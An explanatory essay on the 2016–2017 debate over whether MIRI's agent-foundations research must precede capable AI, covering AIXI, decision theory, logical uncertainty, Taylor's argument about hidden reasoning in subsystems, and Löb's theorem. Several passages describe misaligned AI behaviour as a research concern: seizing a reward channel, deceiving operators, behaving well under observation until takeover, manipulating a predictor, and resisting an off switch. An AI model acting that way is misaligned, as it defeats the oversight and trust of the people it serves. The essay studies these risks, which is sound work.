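# The 2016–2017 debate over whether highly reliable agent design can be deferred

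## What is highly reliable agent design, and what would deferring it mean?

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is research toward a complete description, derived from principles, of how an agent should reason and make decisions. An agent is anything that forms beliefs about the world and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The agents at issue are future AI systems at least as capable as people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, coined the name and did most of the work. In 2016 and 2017, its researchers and some outsiders argued over whether this description had to exist before anyone built very capable AI, or whether the work could wait.

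The name "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD) comes from MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), which splits the problem of making powerful AI safe into three challenges. The first is to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its programmers give it, even in situations they never imagined. The second is to specify good goals, and the third is to get the agent to cooperate while its programmers correct their own mistakes. HRAD is research on the first challenge only, and it makes up four of the agenda's six topics. If it succeeded, programmers could align an agent with some goal, but they would still have to choose which one.

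Soares and Fallenstein thought people might well assemble a superintelligence out of heuristics that nobody understood, but they doubted that anyone could then align it. In a public question-and-answer session that October, MIRI (2016) described the main difficulty as design, meaning that nobody yet knew what properties an aligned system ought to have, and put verification second. MIRI did not claim that capable AI is impossible without the theory, or promise a proof that a given AI is safe, though readers sometimes think it did.

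MIRI was by then mostly a research group, having announced in 2013 that it would cut back on outreach. It added two researchers in 2014 and four in 2015, and hoped to grow its research team to between 13 and 17 people. One staff member guessed that it spent about six hours on research for every hour of outreach. It also divided its research time between the 2014 agenda and a newer programme on machine learning, so HRAD was not its only work.

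### The ideal models that already existed

HRAD did not start from nothing. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor, now known as Solomonoff induction. The predictor sees a string of bits, one at a time, and has to guess what comes next. It considers every computer program that might be producing the string, throws out those whose output contradicts the bits so far, and gives each survivor a weight that depends on its length. The total weight behind a string $x$ is

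$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. To predict the next bit, one compares the weight behind $x$ followed by 0 with the weight behind $x$ followed by 1. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less likely. This is Occam's razor in arithmetic. No real computer can carry out the sum, because doing so would mean knowing what every possible program eventually prints.

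Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds action. On each turn it receives an input, which includes a reward, and produces an output, which affects the environment. It weights possible environments by the same length rule, calculates the expected total reward of every course of action, and chooses the one with the highest. Given unlimited computing power, this looks like a complete recipe for intelligence, and Shane Legg and Hutter later based a formal measure of intelligence on it.

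Soares and Fallenstein had two main objections. First, both models put the agent outside the world it studies, connected to it only by a channel for inputs and (in AIXI's case) outputs, whereas a real AI runs on hardware that is part of the world. Second, AIXI maximises a reward that arrives through its inputs, so a sufficiently capable agent of that kind would benefit from seizing control of the input channel and feeding itself reward, regardless of what the reward was supposed to track.

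The sceptics largely agreed with MIRI's objections to these models. Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that he shared most and perhaps all of them. MIRI concluded from these faults that the field needed a better ideal. Dewey also observed that the existing ideals "don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems", which Issa Rice, in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), reads as a doubt about whether even a precise theory would help. If that doubt is justified, repairing AIXI might produce a more elegant theory that is no more useful to engineers.

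### The four topics

MIRI's first topic, realistic world-models, concerns how an agent can predict a world that it is part of. For example, a computer forecasting the electricity use of the building that houses it cannot treat the building as separate from itself, because the answer depends partly on how long it spends calculating. Such an agent should consider only worlds that contain it, running the program it actually runs. In 2014 nobody could define that set of worlds or say what it means for one of them to be simpler than another. Specifying goals is also difficult. Designers who want as much diamond as possible might define diamond by its arrangement of atoms, but the agent's best model of physics may be a quantum-mechanical one with no list of atoms, so diamond would have to be identified in the model some other way.

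Decision theory, the second topic, is the study of what makes an action the best one available. The usual method is to imagine taking each action and compare the results. This method runs into trouble when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed, since neither player can physically influence the other, and defects. But the copy runs the same program and must make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better. A rule for identical copies is easy to state, but Soares and Fallenstein wanted one that also covers a copy written in a different programming language, or a copy that matches the agent only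 98 per cent of the time.

The example for logical uncertainty is a box containing an elaborate contraption of ramps and levers. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone who knows the exact design may still have no idea which chute it will be, because tracing the ball's path is too much work. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner who knows the design also knows everything that follows from it. Yet an AI thinking through a plan, or predicting what a piece of software will do, is nearly always in this position. MIRI could point to a result on this problem. In 2015 Soares had named five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Scott Garrabrant then developed logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves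 them over time. Soares counted it as serious progress on two of the five problems, maybe three.

The last topic is Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. Software engineers can check that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general that has to run a whole war is harder to check because its value lies in thinking of things the checker would not. Similarly, an AI that designs a smarter successor cannot work out in advance everything the successor would do, or the successor would not be smarter. It has to judge the successor more abstractly. Soares and Fallenstein cared about this because they expected people to build a system that would go on to build or become a superintelligence, in which case the outcome would depend heavily on the first system's judgement.

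Rice found that the public debate never settled how complete the theory would have to be, and separated three versions of the goal. In the most modest, researchers need only a rough theory that makes them much less confused about topics such as counterfactuals. A more ambitious version calls for a theory precise enough to build an agent from scratch. The most demanding calls for a theory that could predict the behavior of any agent, including one that someone else had built with opaque machine learning. Rice doubted that MIRI was pursuing this last version, though some critics may have thought it was. The difference matters for deferral because postponing a rough theory is less risky than postponing one precise enough to build from.

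### The people and the texts

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, and Benya Fallenstein, a researcher there, wrote the agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and had been writing about the alignment problem since the early 2000s. Jessica Taylor joined in 2015, led the machine-learning programme, and wrote careful accounts of where MIRI and its critics disagreed.

Paul Christiano, the main advocate of waiting, was familiar with HRAD. He wrote a technical report for MIRI in 2014 that the agenda cites in its pages on logical uncertainty. He had since moved to aligning systems built with machine learning, and he advised Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky ran. Dewey wrote Open Philanthropy's fullest public assessment of HRAD. Wei Dai, who devised an alternative to causal decision theory called updateless decision theory, belonged to neither MIRI nor Open Philanthropy and questioned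 Christiano closely about his approach.

In the MIRI session, Soares wrote that his disagreement with Christiano was about how hard alignment will be without a "correct theoretically principled understanding" of how a system does its abstract reasoning. He added that some of Open Philanthropy's other advisers did not see this as the central issue.

The main texts, in order:

- 2014: Christiano's essay on stable self-improvement, and MIRI's technical agenda.
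- July 2016: MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning, with Taylor as lead author.
- September 2016: the paper on logical induction; Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research, published with a first grant.
- October 2016: MIRI's public question-and-answer session.
- January 2017: Taylor's posts on the reasons for HRAD and on the disagreement with Christiano.
- July 2017: Dewey's assessment, with a long discussion in the comments.
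- Autumn 2017: Open Philanthropy's second and larger grant to MIRI.

### Three things "it can wait" might mean

Dewey preferred an approach he called learning to reason from humans, in which AI systems learn to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. In August 2017 a commenter on his post, apparently the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, asked whether Dewey thought that the problems of HRAD never need solving, or that they do and the quickest way to solve them is to build AI that learns from people and put it to work on them. The commenter found the second idea more persuasive and suspected that Dewey's post assumed it without saying so.

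There is a third possibility besides the two in the question. Someone who said in 2017 that the theory could wait might have meant any of the following.

*The theory is never needed.* People align AI by other methods, which keep working as systems become more capable. A theory of ideal reasoning might still interest philosophers, but safety would not depend on it. Dewey leaned toward this view when he wrote that if learned reasoning succeeded, HRAD would have little to add.

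*People can develop it later.* Early systems will fail in ways that reveal gaps in understanding, and researchers watching for those gaps will fill them before the stakes become too high. Dewey also made this argument, as a fallback. It depends on failures that happen early, do limited damage and point fairly clearly to their cause. *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, an essay the same commenter cited as his own, uses an invented example that shows how a serious fault could stay hidden through the very period in which people are supposed to learn from it. A robot has learned human values nearly perfectly, but each second it has a one in 100 million chance of deciding to take over the world. It would probably pass a year of continuous safety tests (the chance is about 73 per cent), and on average it would turn dangerous after about three years.

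*Aligned AI can develop it.* Researchers align a first generation of systems without the theory, and those systems then do whatever theoretical work their successors require. This possibility attracted the commenter, and its most developed form was Christiano's programme. It is a weaker claim than saying the theory is never needed, since the theory may turn out to be essential for systems far beyond human level. But it has the added requirement that people be able to trust the early systems' research before they have the theory that might have helped them judge it.

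MIRI accepted part of this last idea from the start. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that early smarter-than-human systems could take over the design of safer ones if people could trust their research enough, and that not every part of the problem needed solving in advance. Their example of a task people could safely delegate was computer vision, which a capable automated engineer could improve even if its own vision was poor at first. They chose their topics partly because they thought machines could not safely take those over, so the dispute over delegation was about which problems to delegate.

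The three meanings also need different evidence. A new alignment method that works well on today's systems is weak evidence that the theory is never needed, since future systems may differ. It is almost no evidence about whether people would notice in time if the method began to fail. An AI that proves hard theorems makes it more plausible that machines could finish the theory, but doesn't show whether anyone should trust them to choose the right definitions. A person can accept one meaning while rejecting the others. Someone who thinks that no AI can be aligned without the theory must reject the first and third, but can still hope that human researchers will work it out later, if AI developers give them the time.

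## Why did MIRI think the theory had to come before capable AI?

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) ranks HRAD among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. The difficulty was partly that outsiders could not work out exactly what the argument for it was. Dewey and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy spent more than 100 hours trying to write out a detailed case, including conversations with MIRI. The detailed versions did not persuade them and did not seem to capture MIRI's views very well, so in July 2017 Dewey instead used a short version that he and Karnofsky had worded themselves. Six months earlier, Taylor had published a more specific argument about where inside an AI system the reasoning happens. The two arguments have different weak points, and a reader can reject either one and still accept the other.

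### The basic case

Dewey's version has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and many plausible systems will become so capable that nobody can step in to correct them.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions don't really know what they are doing, and will make many mistakes.
3. Even a minor mistake in the design of an advanced system is likely to make it catastrophically misaligned.
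4. So without that description, designers will probably cause a catastrophe, and the right way to build advanced AI is to get the description first.

As Dewey understood MIRI's case, the theory was valuable because it would protect against problems that nobody had thought of, so the case did not depend on a particular kind of disaster. He compared HRAD to basic science, which people take up because something fundamental confuses them. He thought basic science had an outstanding record, and gave Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing as examples. Basic science also gives engineers a language for stating guarantees and helps them design better tests.

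Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that certain systems would pass a point of no return and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they have some description of what it is doing that makes them confident in it. But MIRI's argument depends on stronger claims than these. "Some plausible mistakes" is a weaker claim than "even minor mistakes", and a description that inspires confidence could be an account of how the system learned from people and why that learning is reliable, rather than a theory of ideal reasoning. The first three steps give no reason to think that only MIRI's kind of understanding would be enough. By Dewey's account, MIRI's leaders allowed some chance that another approach would make HRAD unnecessary, but they did not know of one.

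The first step also depends on how fast AI becomes powerful. One commenter on Dewey's post suggested that HRAD makes most sense if capability jumps suddenly, because developers then get a single attempt and must have the fundamentals right. If AI improves gradually, they can test systems without risking catastrophe, try several safety methods and keep what works. Another commenter replied that slow progress might not help. An AI with the wrong goals that still depends on people has a reason to behave well, since people would shut it down if it behaved badly, so years could pass without visible signs of trouble. This is a serious objection to judging an AI by its behaviour alone, but it applies only to systems that can understand their position and hide their goals. Weaker systems might still give developers useful warnings.

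### Mistakes made without understanding

The second step needs the most support, because engineers often build things that work without a theory of them. Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up and amplify an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. A simulation limited to the features the experimenters considered relevant would not have revealed that the circuit needed the computer. The experiment shows that a search can succeed for reasons its designers left out of their model. It is weaker evidence for putting theory first, since nobody has said which theory would have predicted the radio.

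Soares and Fallenstein wanted designers to know precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. They conceded that the second part of this understanding has to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist, so even under MIRI's strictest position, only the first part could come early.

MIRI's model for the early half was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe examined the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and rightly called it a hoax, partly because he believed no machine could play chess. He argued that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by laying out the tree of all possible games and working backwards from their results.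 The full tree is far too big to build, and Deep Blue didn't beat the human world champion until 46 years later. But trees and backtracking gave programmers the concepts they needed to explain why a given shortcut ought to work.

The chess analogy is flawed because programmers needed Shannon's ideas to get a machine to play well at all, whereas MIRI feared that people would build very capable AI without the corresponding ideas. A July 2015 MIRI essay gives a better example. Researchers could probably have taken neural networks quite far without any formal probability theory, but they would have lacked important ways of checking their work. They could not have looked for possibilities to which a system gives zero probability, and which it therefore can never learn. They also could not have stated the assumption that training examples are independent draws from the same source, so they would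 have had trouble telling when it fails. In this example the theory makes systems more reliable but isn't needed to make them capable, which is the relationship MIRI had in mind. The example doesn't show how dangerous the unreliable systems would be.

One reader of the agenda doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed. The reader thought the two had to evolve together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The reply conceded that a chess program is much easier to make with a computer to run it on, but maintained that Shannon's theoretical work was still real progress.

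MIRI looked for missing concepts by asking what it would still be unable to do if the problem were far simpler. Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and an indestructible box that displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. The programmer could solve computer vision by brute force, with a program that works much as AIXI does. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the program's best plan might be to open it and rig the score. But even with that computer, nobody could write a program to fill the universe with diamond. No box would score the result, so the program would have to identify diamond inside its own model of the world. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a theory, but it cannot show which gaps engineers must fill before they can build something safe.

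### What Soares changed

Soares called Dewey's summary "decent" but reworded the third step. He would have said that designers can make many early mistakes that seem small but leave the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision made in the early 1970s about how the programming language C stores text. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the front. A program copying text therefore has no stored length to check against the space set aside. If the text is too long, it overwrites whatever is next to that space in memory, a flaw that attackers were still exploiting decades later.

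The comparison illustrates well how a small early choice can cause serious problems later. It is weaker support for the claim that designers need a theory, because storing the length was a well-understood alternative. The designers of C lacked foresight about how people would use and attack their language.

Soares did not think the code of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, had to be free of bugs or proven safe before anyone ran it. He expected any large piece of software to contain plenty of trivial flaws. He thought even a serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working, and that another likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it. If a safety-conscious team asked MIRI how its project would probably fail, Soares wrote, the two most likely answers were that the team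 would be unable to reach AGI, or that it would easily see its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable amount of time.

Dewey found this particularly helpful to know, and it changes the argument considerably. In Dewey's wording the danger is a hidden mistake in a system that looks fine, whereas in Soares's a careful team usually notices the problem and gets stuck. A stuck team is dangerous mainly because less careful teams may not stop, so the case for doing the theory early then depends on how much time the careful team has. The two sides are also closer than the original four steps suggest. Dewey hoped that researchers would learn from early failures what they did not understand. Soares expected visible failures too, but he doubted that anyone could repair the causes quickly.

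Soares's reason was that developers have to direct the system's thinking at the right problems and make sure it solves them in the way they want, which he thought would be particularly difficult to "hack together from scratch late in development". For example, any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face logical uncertainty as well as uncertainty about the facts. Designers who understand only uncertainty about the facts would have to make many key decisions by guesswork and trial and error. This is plausible, but Soares gave no example of an AI project that had run into such difficulty, and in 2017 there was hardly any advanced AI to draw one from.

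A commenter named Kaj offered a precedent from ordinary software. When several processes work on the same data at once, they may change it in the wrong order or wait for each other forever. To reason about this, people developed temporal logics, in which a programmer can write a requirement such as "a process that wants a resource will eventually get it" and then design the code to satisfy it. The logic covers only some requirements and not, for example, memory use. Kaj suggested that a mature HRAD might similarly provide a formal model for part of an AI's design, which would be useful but more modest than a complete description of the system. But in this precedent people developed the logic after the problems had appeared, which is the order that those who favoured waiting expected.

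### Particular failures or general understanding

Dewey had presented HRAD as protection against unknown problems. Soares gave these problems less weight and wrote that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure that are easy to foresee. This puzzled Dewey, who had thought that listing failures was the wrong way to understand HRAD. Soares had also said that MIRI did not study logical uncertainty, his own example, with any concrete failure in mind. Dewey asked which foreseeable failures the work was supposed to address.

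MIRI described three ways a capable system could fail. It may push toward extreme solutions that its designers never considered. It may pursue a measure that matches what people want only while the system is weak. And it may do better by its own measure when its programmers believe false things, which gives it a reason to mislead them. MIRI expected progress on a topic such as counterfactual reasoning (working out what would happen if the agent acted differently) to improve people's understanding of AGI in general, and so to help with all three failures and perhaps others, rather than to solve one in particular. But MIRI would have chosen other topics if it had expected very different failures.

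This agrees with what Soares had told Open Philanthropy the year before. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) wrote that MIRI's researchers tried to design an aligned AI in theory, with unlimited computing power, and paid attention to obstacles they could not overcome even in principle. In most cases, he wrote, they did not start from an imagined disaster and work back to a research topic.

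Studying topics that are supposed to help somewhat with everything is a reasonable way to do basic research, but it makes the case for HRAD hard to check. If a topic addressed one particular failure, a critic could build a small system that fails in that way and see whether the theory prevents it. There is no comparable test for these broader topics. A commenter on Taylor's argument made much the same complaint and asked for toy examples of failure, and someone replied by pointing to Taylor's example of Solomonoff induction.

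### Reasoning at the top and reasoning inside

Taylor wrote her argument after talking with Soares and with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford. It depends on a distinction between top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand as an algorithm, and subsystem reasoning, which arises from the top level. By default, the designers do not understand the subsystem reasoning.

The designers of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, understood its search through possible continuations, its training by self-play, and the procedure that adjusted its neural networks. They did not understand in the same way how the trained network looks at a board and suggests a move. The network might be predicting consequences in its own way. But Taylor thought the parts the designers understood explained most of AlphaGo's strength, so any reasoning inside the network did not dominate its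 play.

Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that weights every possible program by its length, is her example of a system in which it would. The designers understand the top level perfectly, since it just keeps the programs that have predicted well. But some of those programs simulate entire universes, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how agents inside them could manipulate the predictor. A few bits can specify a lawful universe, as in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules can produce rich results. Agents with preferences may well appear somewhere in such a universe. If they work out that someone is using the predictor to make decisions, they have a reason to influence what it predicts. Their program can keep its weight by giving correct bits for a long time, then give a false one when an important decision depends on it.

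*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation in which the false bit would do damage. People plan to seal someone in a room to think for a year, and use the predictor to learn that person's conclusions ahead of time. If other agents are steering the predictor, those agents can choose the advice that people receive.

Researchers disagree about whether such programs would have most of the weight, and no physical computer can run Solomonoff induction. But the example shows that a designer can completely understand a learning procedure without understanding the reasoners it selects. In 2017, nobody had much evidence about whether training on real hardware would select anything similar.

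### Taylor's five steps

Taylor described MIRI's main concern in terms of pivotal acts and consequentialist reasoning. A pivotal act is an action large enough to end the danger from other AI projects. Consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions by predicting their results and comparing those results with a goal.

1. The first AI systems able to carry out a pivotal act will rely on good consequentialist reasoning.
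2. AI development will not, by default, produce good consequentialist reasoning at the top level.
3. So in those first systems it will happen in subsystems.
4. Consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
5. So the first systems capable of pivotal acts will have the wrong goals and will cause a catastrophe.

Taylor used "good" to mean roughly as good as a person's. People can predict complicated situations involving other people, carry out plans that take months or years, and think through how to write a program. She noted that the AI of the time could not do these things.

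Cotton-Barratt replied by ranking the steps by how much he believed them. He accepted step 3 as a matter of logic. He thought catastrophe was quite likely if the systems were extremely powerful and less likely if their power was modest. Taylor answered that a system capable of a pivotal act is extremely powerful by definition. Cotton-Barratt then suggested that systems might become able to stabilise the world before any could destroy it, or that no single system would ever be capable of a pivotal act. There might instead be many systems with different goals, and it was unclear that these would cause a catastrophe. Taylor agreed that this made things messier, but she thought one of the main dangers in that world was that agents with the wrong goals would find ways to cooperate with each other.

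The two also disagreed about whether a trained system's goals would be random. Cotton-Barratt's first thought was that training selects for good performance and so should push a system toward a reasonable goal, although the Solomonoff example had surprised him and made him less sure. Taylor thought selection would tell designers little about a system's goals, because agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to do well at whatever task keeps them in existence, and training selects only for how well they do. She was somewhat uncertain, but thought it plausible but unlikely that a goal would end up matching the task if an agent's survival depended directly on its performance. The argument depends heavily on this step, because an opaque subsystem is dangerous only if its goals are wrong. Taylor's reply shows that good performance can't prove good goals, but not that the goals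 will be random.

Neither of them had a firm view on whether the understood part of an AI would keep control by default. Another commenter was confident that it would not, because systems that learn how to learn would outperform the algorithms people wrote. This commenter expected the reasoning inside those systems to be a pile of hacks with no simple complete description. That view supports Taylor's second step but undermines MIRI's remedy, since a theory of the simple core of reasoning would explain little about such a system.

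Cotton-Barratt doubted step 1 most. He expected the first systems capable of a pivotal act to reason about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo reasons about moves on a board without representing the physical world. He did not find this wholly reassuring, because a domain could still be broad enough for misbehaviour to cause serious harm, but he thought that controlling the scope of a system's domain was a promising approach. Taylor was also somewhat sceptical of step 1. She thought it depended on how much competitive advantage a project gains from general reasoning, and how much advantage careful projects have over careless ones, for instance because they have more resources.

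Another commenter wondered whether the argument needs step 1, since poor or narrow consequentialist reasoning with the wrong goal might also be dangerous. The commenter added that people and AI tools working together would have to reason about consequences to choose a pivotal act. That is a fair point about the combined system, but if people supply the goal and can follow the planning, they can see much of the reasoning, and the steps about hidden reasoning and random goals are much weaker.

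### Capability without understanding

Soares objected to one part of Taylor's account, which said that MIRI expected to find a simple core of good reasoning and thought it important for AI capabilities. He thought the core was probably simple, in the sense that a short program could express it, and that people who understood it would be better able to build systems whose important reasoning happens "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". But he did not think anyone had to understand it to build a highly capable AI. He wrote that he would have been "less worried by a decent margin" if he had thought such understanding was necessary.

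Soares thought that people could build an overwhelmingly powerful system by methods they did not understand, and that such a system would be much harder to align. If capable AI instead required the theory, nobody could build the dangerous system until somebody had the understanding that might make it safe. Taylor asked whether Soares at least believed that the simple core must appear somewhere inside any highly capable system. He found this plausible, at least for designs that people could reach, but he was not very confident of it and did not base his argument on it.

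MIRI expected that people could build a capable AI that nobody understands, so such an AI does not refute its position. In MIRI's October 2016 question-and-answer session, Soares wrote that he worried most about scientists learning to build misaligned AGI well before they learned to build aligned AGI. His top priority was for the first AGI designs to be ones that people could align in practice.

Soares thought that he and Open Philanthropy's advisers both expected that, by default, people would not understand the first smarter-than-human systems. He guessed that they disagreed, as he and Christiano did, about how hard alignment would be without that understanding. They may also have disagreed about whether basic research could change which kind of AI comes first. Soares had in mind a change as large as the one from expert systems, which follow rules that people write, to deep learning. He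 was more optimistic about this than the advisers were, and MIRI's plan depended on such a change being possible, since even an excellent theory would not help if developers kept building systems to which it didn't apply. One commenter on Dewey's post recalled Soares comparing the hoped-for insights with Judea Pearl's work on causal models, and thought MIRI had not given very good arguments for expecting insights that would simply make AI better.

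### Four ways out

Taylor saw four possible routes to aligned AI.

People could use only limited AI and do the long-range planning themselves. On this view, a pivotal act does not require an AI that is good at general consequentialist reasoning. This approach would be less efficient, because the planning would take a lot of human labour and people may be much worse at it than a superintelligent system. It could still succeed if the important tasks do not need much consequentialist reasoning, or if global coordination keeps less cautious developers from taking advantage of the difference in efficiency.

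Developers could also hope that the reasoning they understand stays in control, as it did in AlphaGo. Taylor doubted this mainly because nobody had a theory of good reasoning even in principle, and theory usually lags behind practice. But AlphaGo's search already handles some logical uncertainty, since it has to judge positions without calculating every continuation, and the lack of a full theory had not caused any apparent problem. Researchers might keep developing an informal understanding that is good enough, and concentrate on giving systems the right objectives and preventing side effects. MIRI had a strong intuition that this would not work. Taylor said the details left her somewhat confused.

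A third route is to align a messy AI whose good reasoning happens in a hidden subsystem. This was the main part of Christiano's programme, and it requires a way to give that subsystem a goal that isn't random.

The remaining route is HRAD, in which researchers would find the core of good consequentialist reasoning and make sure that people build AI around it. It is the only one of the four routes that clearly needs the theory before capable AI. Taylor's five steps therefore support HRAD only to the extent that the other three routes look worse, and the steps don't include that comparison.

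She also acknowledged that even if researchers should study good reasoning, nobody had cleanly argued that they should do it through MIRI's particular topics. They could instead study how to train systems that plan with a learned model of the world. She wrote that the focus on problems like decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

### The intuitions underneath

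In another post that month, Taylor tried to write down these intuitions, and she confirmed with Soares that they resembled some of his main ones. She separated them from the beliefs that MIRI and Christiano shared despite disagreeing about the theory. Both sides thought that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that advanced agents would by default seek resources and deceive their operators. They also agreed that maximising a simple objective usually has strange results, and that patching individual failures would not fix the underlying problem.

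The central intuition is that people can resolve a confusion by working out what algorithm in their own minds would produce it. Taylor's example was free will, which Daniel Dennett approaches by asking what kind of decision-making process would feel free to the agent running it. She thought a good answer would clear up much of the puzzle. MIRI hoped to treat intelligence the same way, on the view that something can look messy merely because nobody has yet found the simple principles behind it.

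A related intuition is that people who don't do this work tend to hide their confusion inside a system and stop noticing it. Suppose researchers train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true. If the network becomes good at this, it must be handling logical uncertainty somehow. But the researchers still haven't learned how logical uncertainty should be handled, because the answer is buried in the network's learned parameters. Taylor thought mainstream AI researchers often did this, and so would learn little about the most confusing aspects of intelligence even as their systems improved.

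MIRI wanted to resolve the confusion so that it could explain why a system behaves as it does. Taylor gave the example of minimax, a method for playing games in which a player assumes that the opponent will always make the best reply. Someone could have discovered it by observing how people think ahead in a game. When a program chooses a move by minimax, its designers can follow the reasoning because they can imagine thinking the same way. MIRI wanted a similar explanation for an AI that assists people, perhaps by having its designers consider how they would assist aliens. Without one, it is hard to see why anyone should believe that the AI is aligned.

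The last intuition is that simple rules of reasoning work even where nobody can check the answers soon. For example, scientists make judgments about distant galaxies they will never visit. A brute-force search might find agents that reason this well but have goals of their own, so to keep up, an aligned system would need a safe way to acquire the same ability. Christiano mostly agreed with this intuition, and Taylor considered that a great deal of progress.

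There are also reasons to distrust these intuitions. Taylor noted that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, which has a few grand principles and a huge amount of detail that simple rules don't capture. AI researchers had often tried to formalise how people do something, but this did not always produce the most capable systems. The success of deep learning suggested that machines usually do better when they learn the rules themselves. Free will is also an easy case for MIRI's method, because there the method only has to clear up people's confusion. An account of intelligence that did the same might still not help anyone build a system that can compete with trained ones.

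In a later debate, some participants suggested that MIRI expected a theory of rationality to be as exact as momentum in physics, when it might turn out to be more like evolutionary fitness, a real but looser idea. One defender of the work agreed that fitness was the closer comparison, but replied that evolutionary biologists take fitness very seriously.

Soares gave one fairly explicit argument for two of the topics. He described an AI's whole task as a search for an action $a$ that makes $f(a)$ large, where $f(a)$ measures how good the universe will be if the agent takes action $a$. No agent can calculate $f$ exactly, so it needs a way to estimate the results of calculations it cannot finish, which is the problem of logical uncertainty. It also needs to know what "if the agent takes action $a$" means when only one action will really happen, which is the problem of decision theory. Soares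 found it worrying that nobody knew how to do either properly, even in principle. His argument explains why both topics belong in a complete theory of ideal agents, but it does not establish that designers need them to build a safe AI. People choose actions every day without having settled either question.

In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky said he expected the useful results to look simple. An idea that developers could adapt for a safe AI would probably have a core that takes about three paragraphs to explain, and reviewers would think they could have come up with it themselves. He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still struggling with a confusing subject. He expected early progress to consist mainly of getting people to see that a problem existed. For example, someone might joke that holding an AI's off switch could be dangerous without noticing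 that nobody knows how to design an agent that is indifferent to whether people press it.

Soares acknowledged that such intuitions are very hard to pass on, and hoped they would become easier to judge as MIRI solved problems or failed to. In the 2016 session he wrote that logical induction had made him more confident in MIRI's mathematical intuitions and in its approach to large, vague problems. He added that logical induction was one step, and not a tool for aligning AI systems. It is good evidence that MIRI could pick problems on which progress was possible, but it isn't evidence about whether those problems had to come first.

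## Does an AI need a theory of self-trust before it can safely build its successor?

The two sides disagreed more directly about Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself, than about any other HRAD topic. MIRI pointed to a theorem that seemed to prevent a careful AI from approving its own successor. Christiano knew the theorem but expected any AI that reasons as well as a person to cope with the problem without special help.

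MIRI used an AI that acts only on formal proofs as its model. Soares and Fallenstein noted that people often use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. They thought an AI might need similar certainty before making a dangerous change to itself, even if most of its reasoning was less formal.

### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms together with rules for deriving proofs from them. Suppose it is strong enough to express arithmetic, which also lets it express statements about its own proofs. Write $T\vdash P$ for "$T$ proves $P$", and write $\Box P$ for the sentence inside $T$ that expresses the same fact. Anyone who relies on $T$ presumably believes that whatever it proves is true, and would like $T$ to prove $\Box P\to P$ for every sentence $P$. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that

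$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box P\to P),\ \text{then } T\vdash P.$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$" only if it proves $P$. A theory that proved this conditional for every sentence would prove every sentence, including the false ones.

To prove this, suppose $T$ proves $\Box P\to P$. A method of Kurt Gödel's gives a self-referential sentence $L$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box L\to P$ ("if $L$ is provable, then $P$").

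1. If $T$ proves $L$, it also proves the equivalent sentence $\Box L\to P$. $T$ can follow this reasoning about itself, so it proves $\Box L\to\Box(\Box L\to P)$.
2. If $T$ proves $L$, it can also prove that it does, and $T$ knows this too: $\Box L\to\Box\Box L$. Combining this with step 1 gives $\Box L\to\Box P$.
3. By assumption $\Box P\to P$, so $T$ proves $\Box L\to P$.
4. That sentence is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ has now proved $L$, and therefore also proves $\Box L$.
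5. From $\Box L$ and step 3, $T$ proves $P$.

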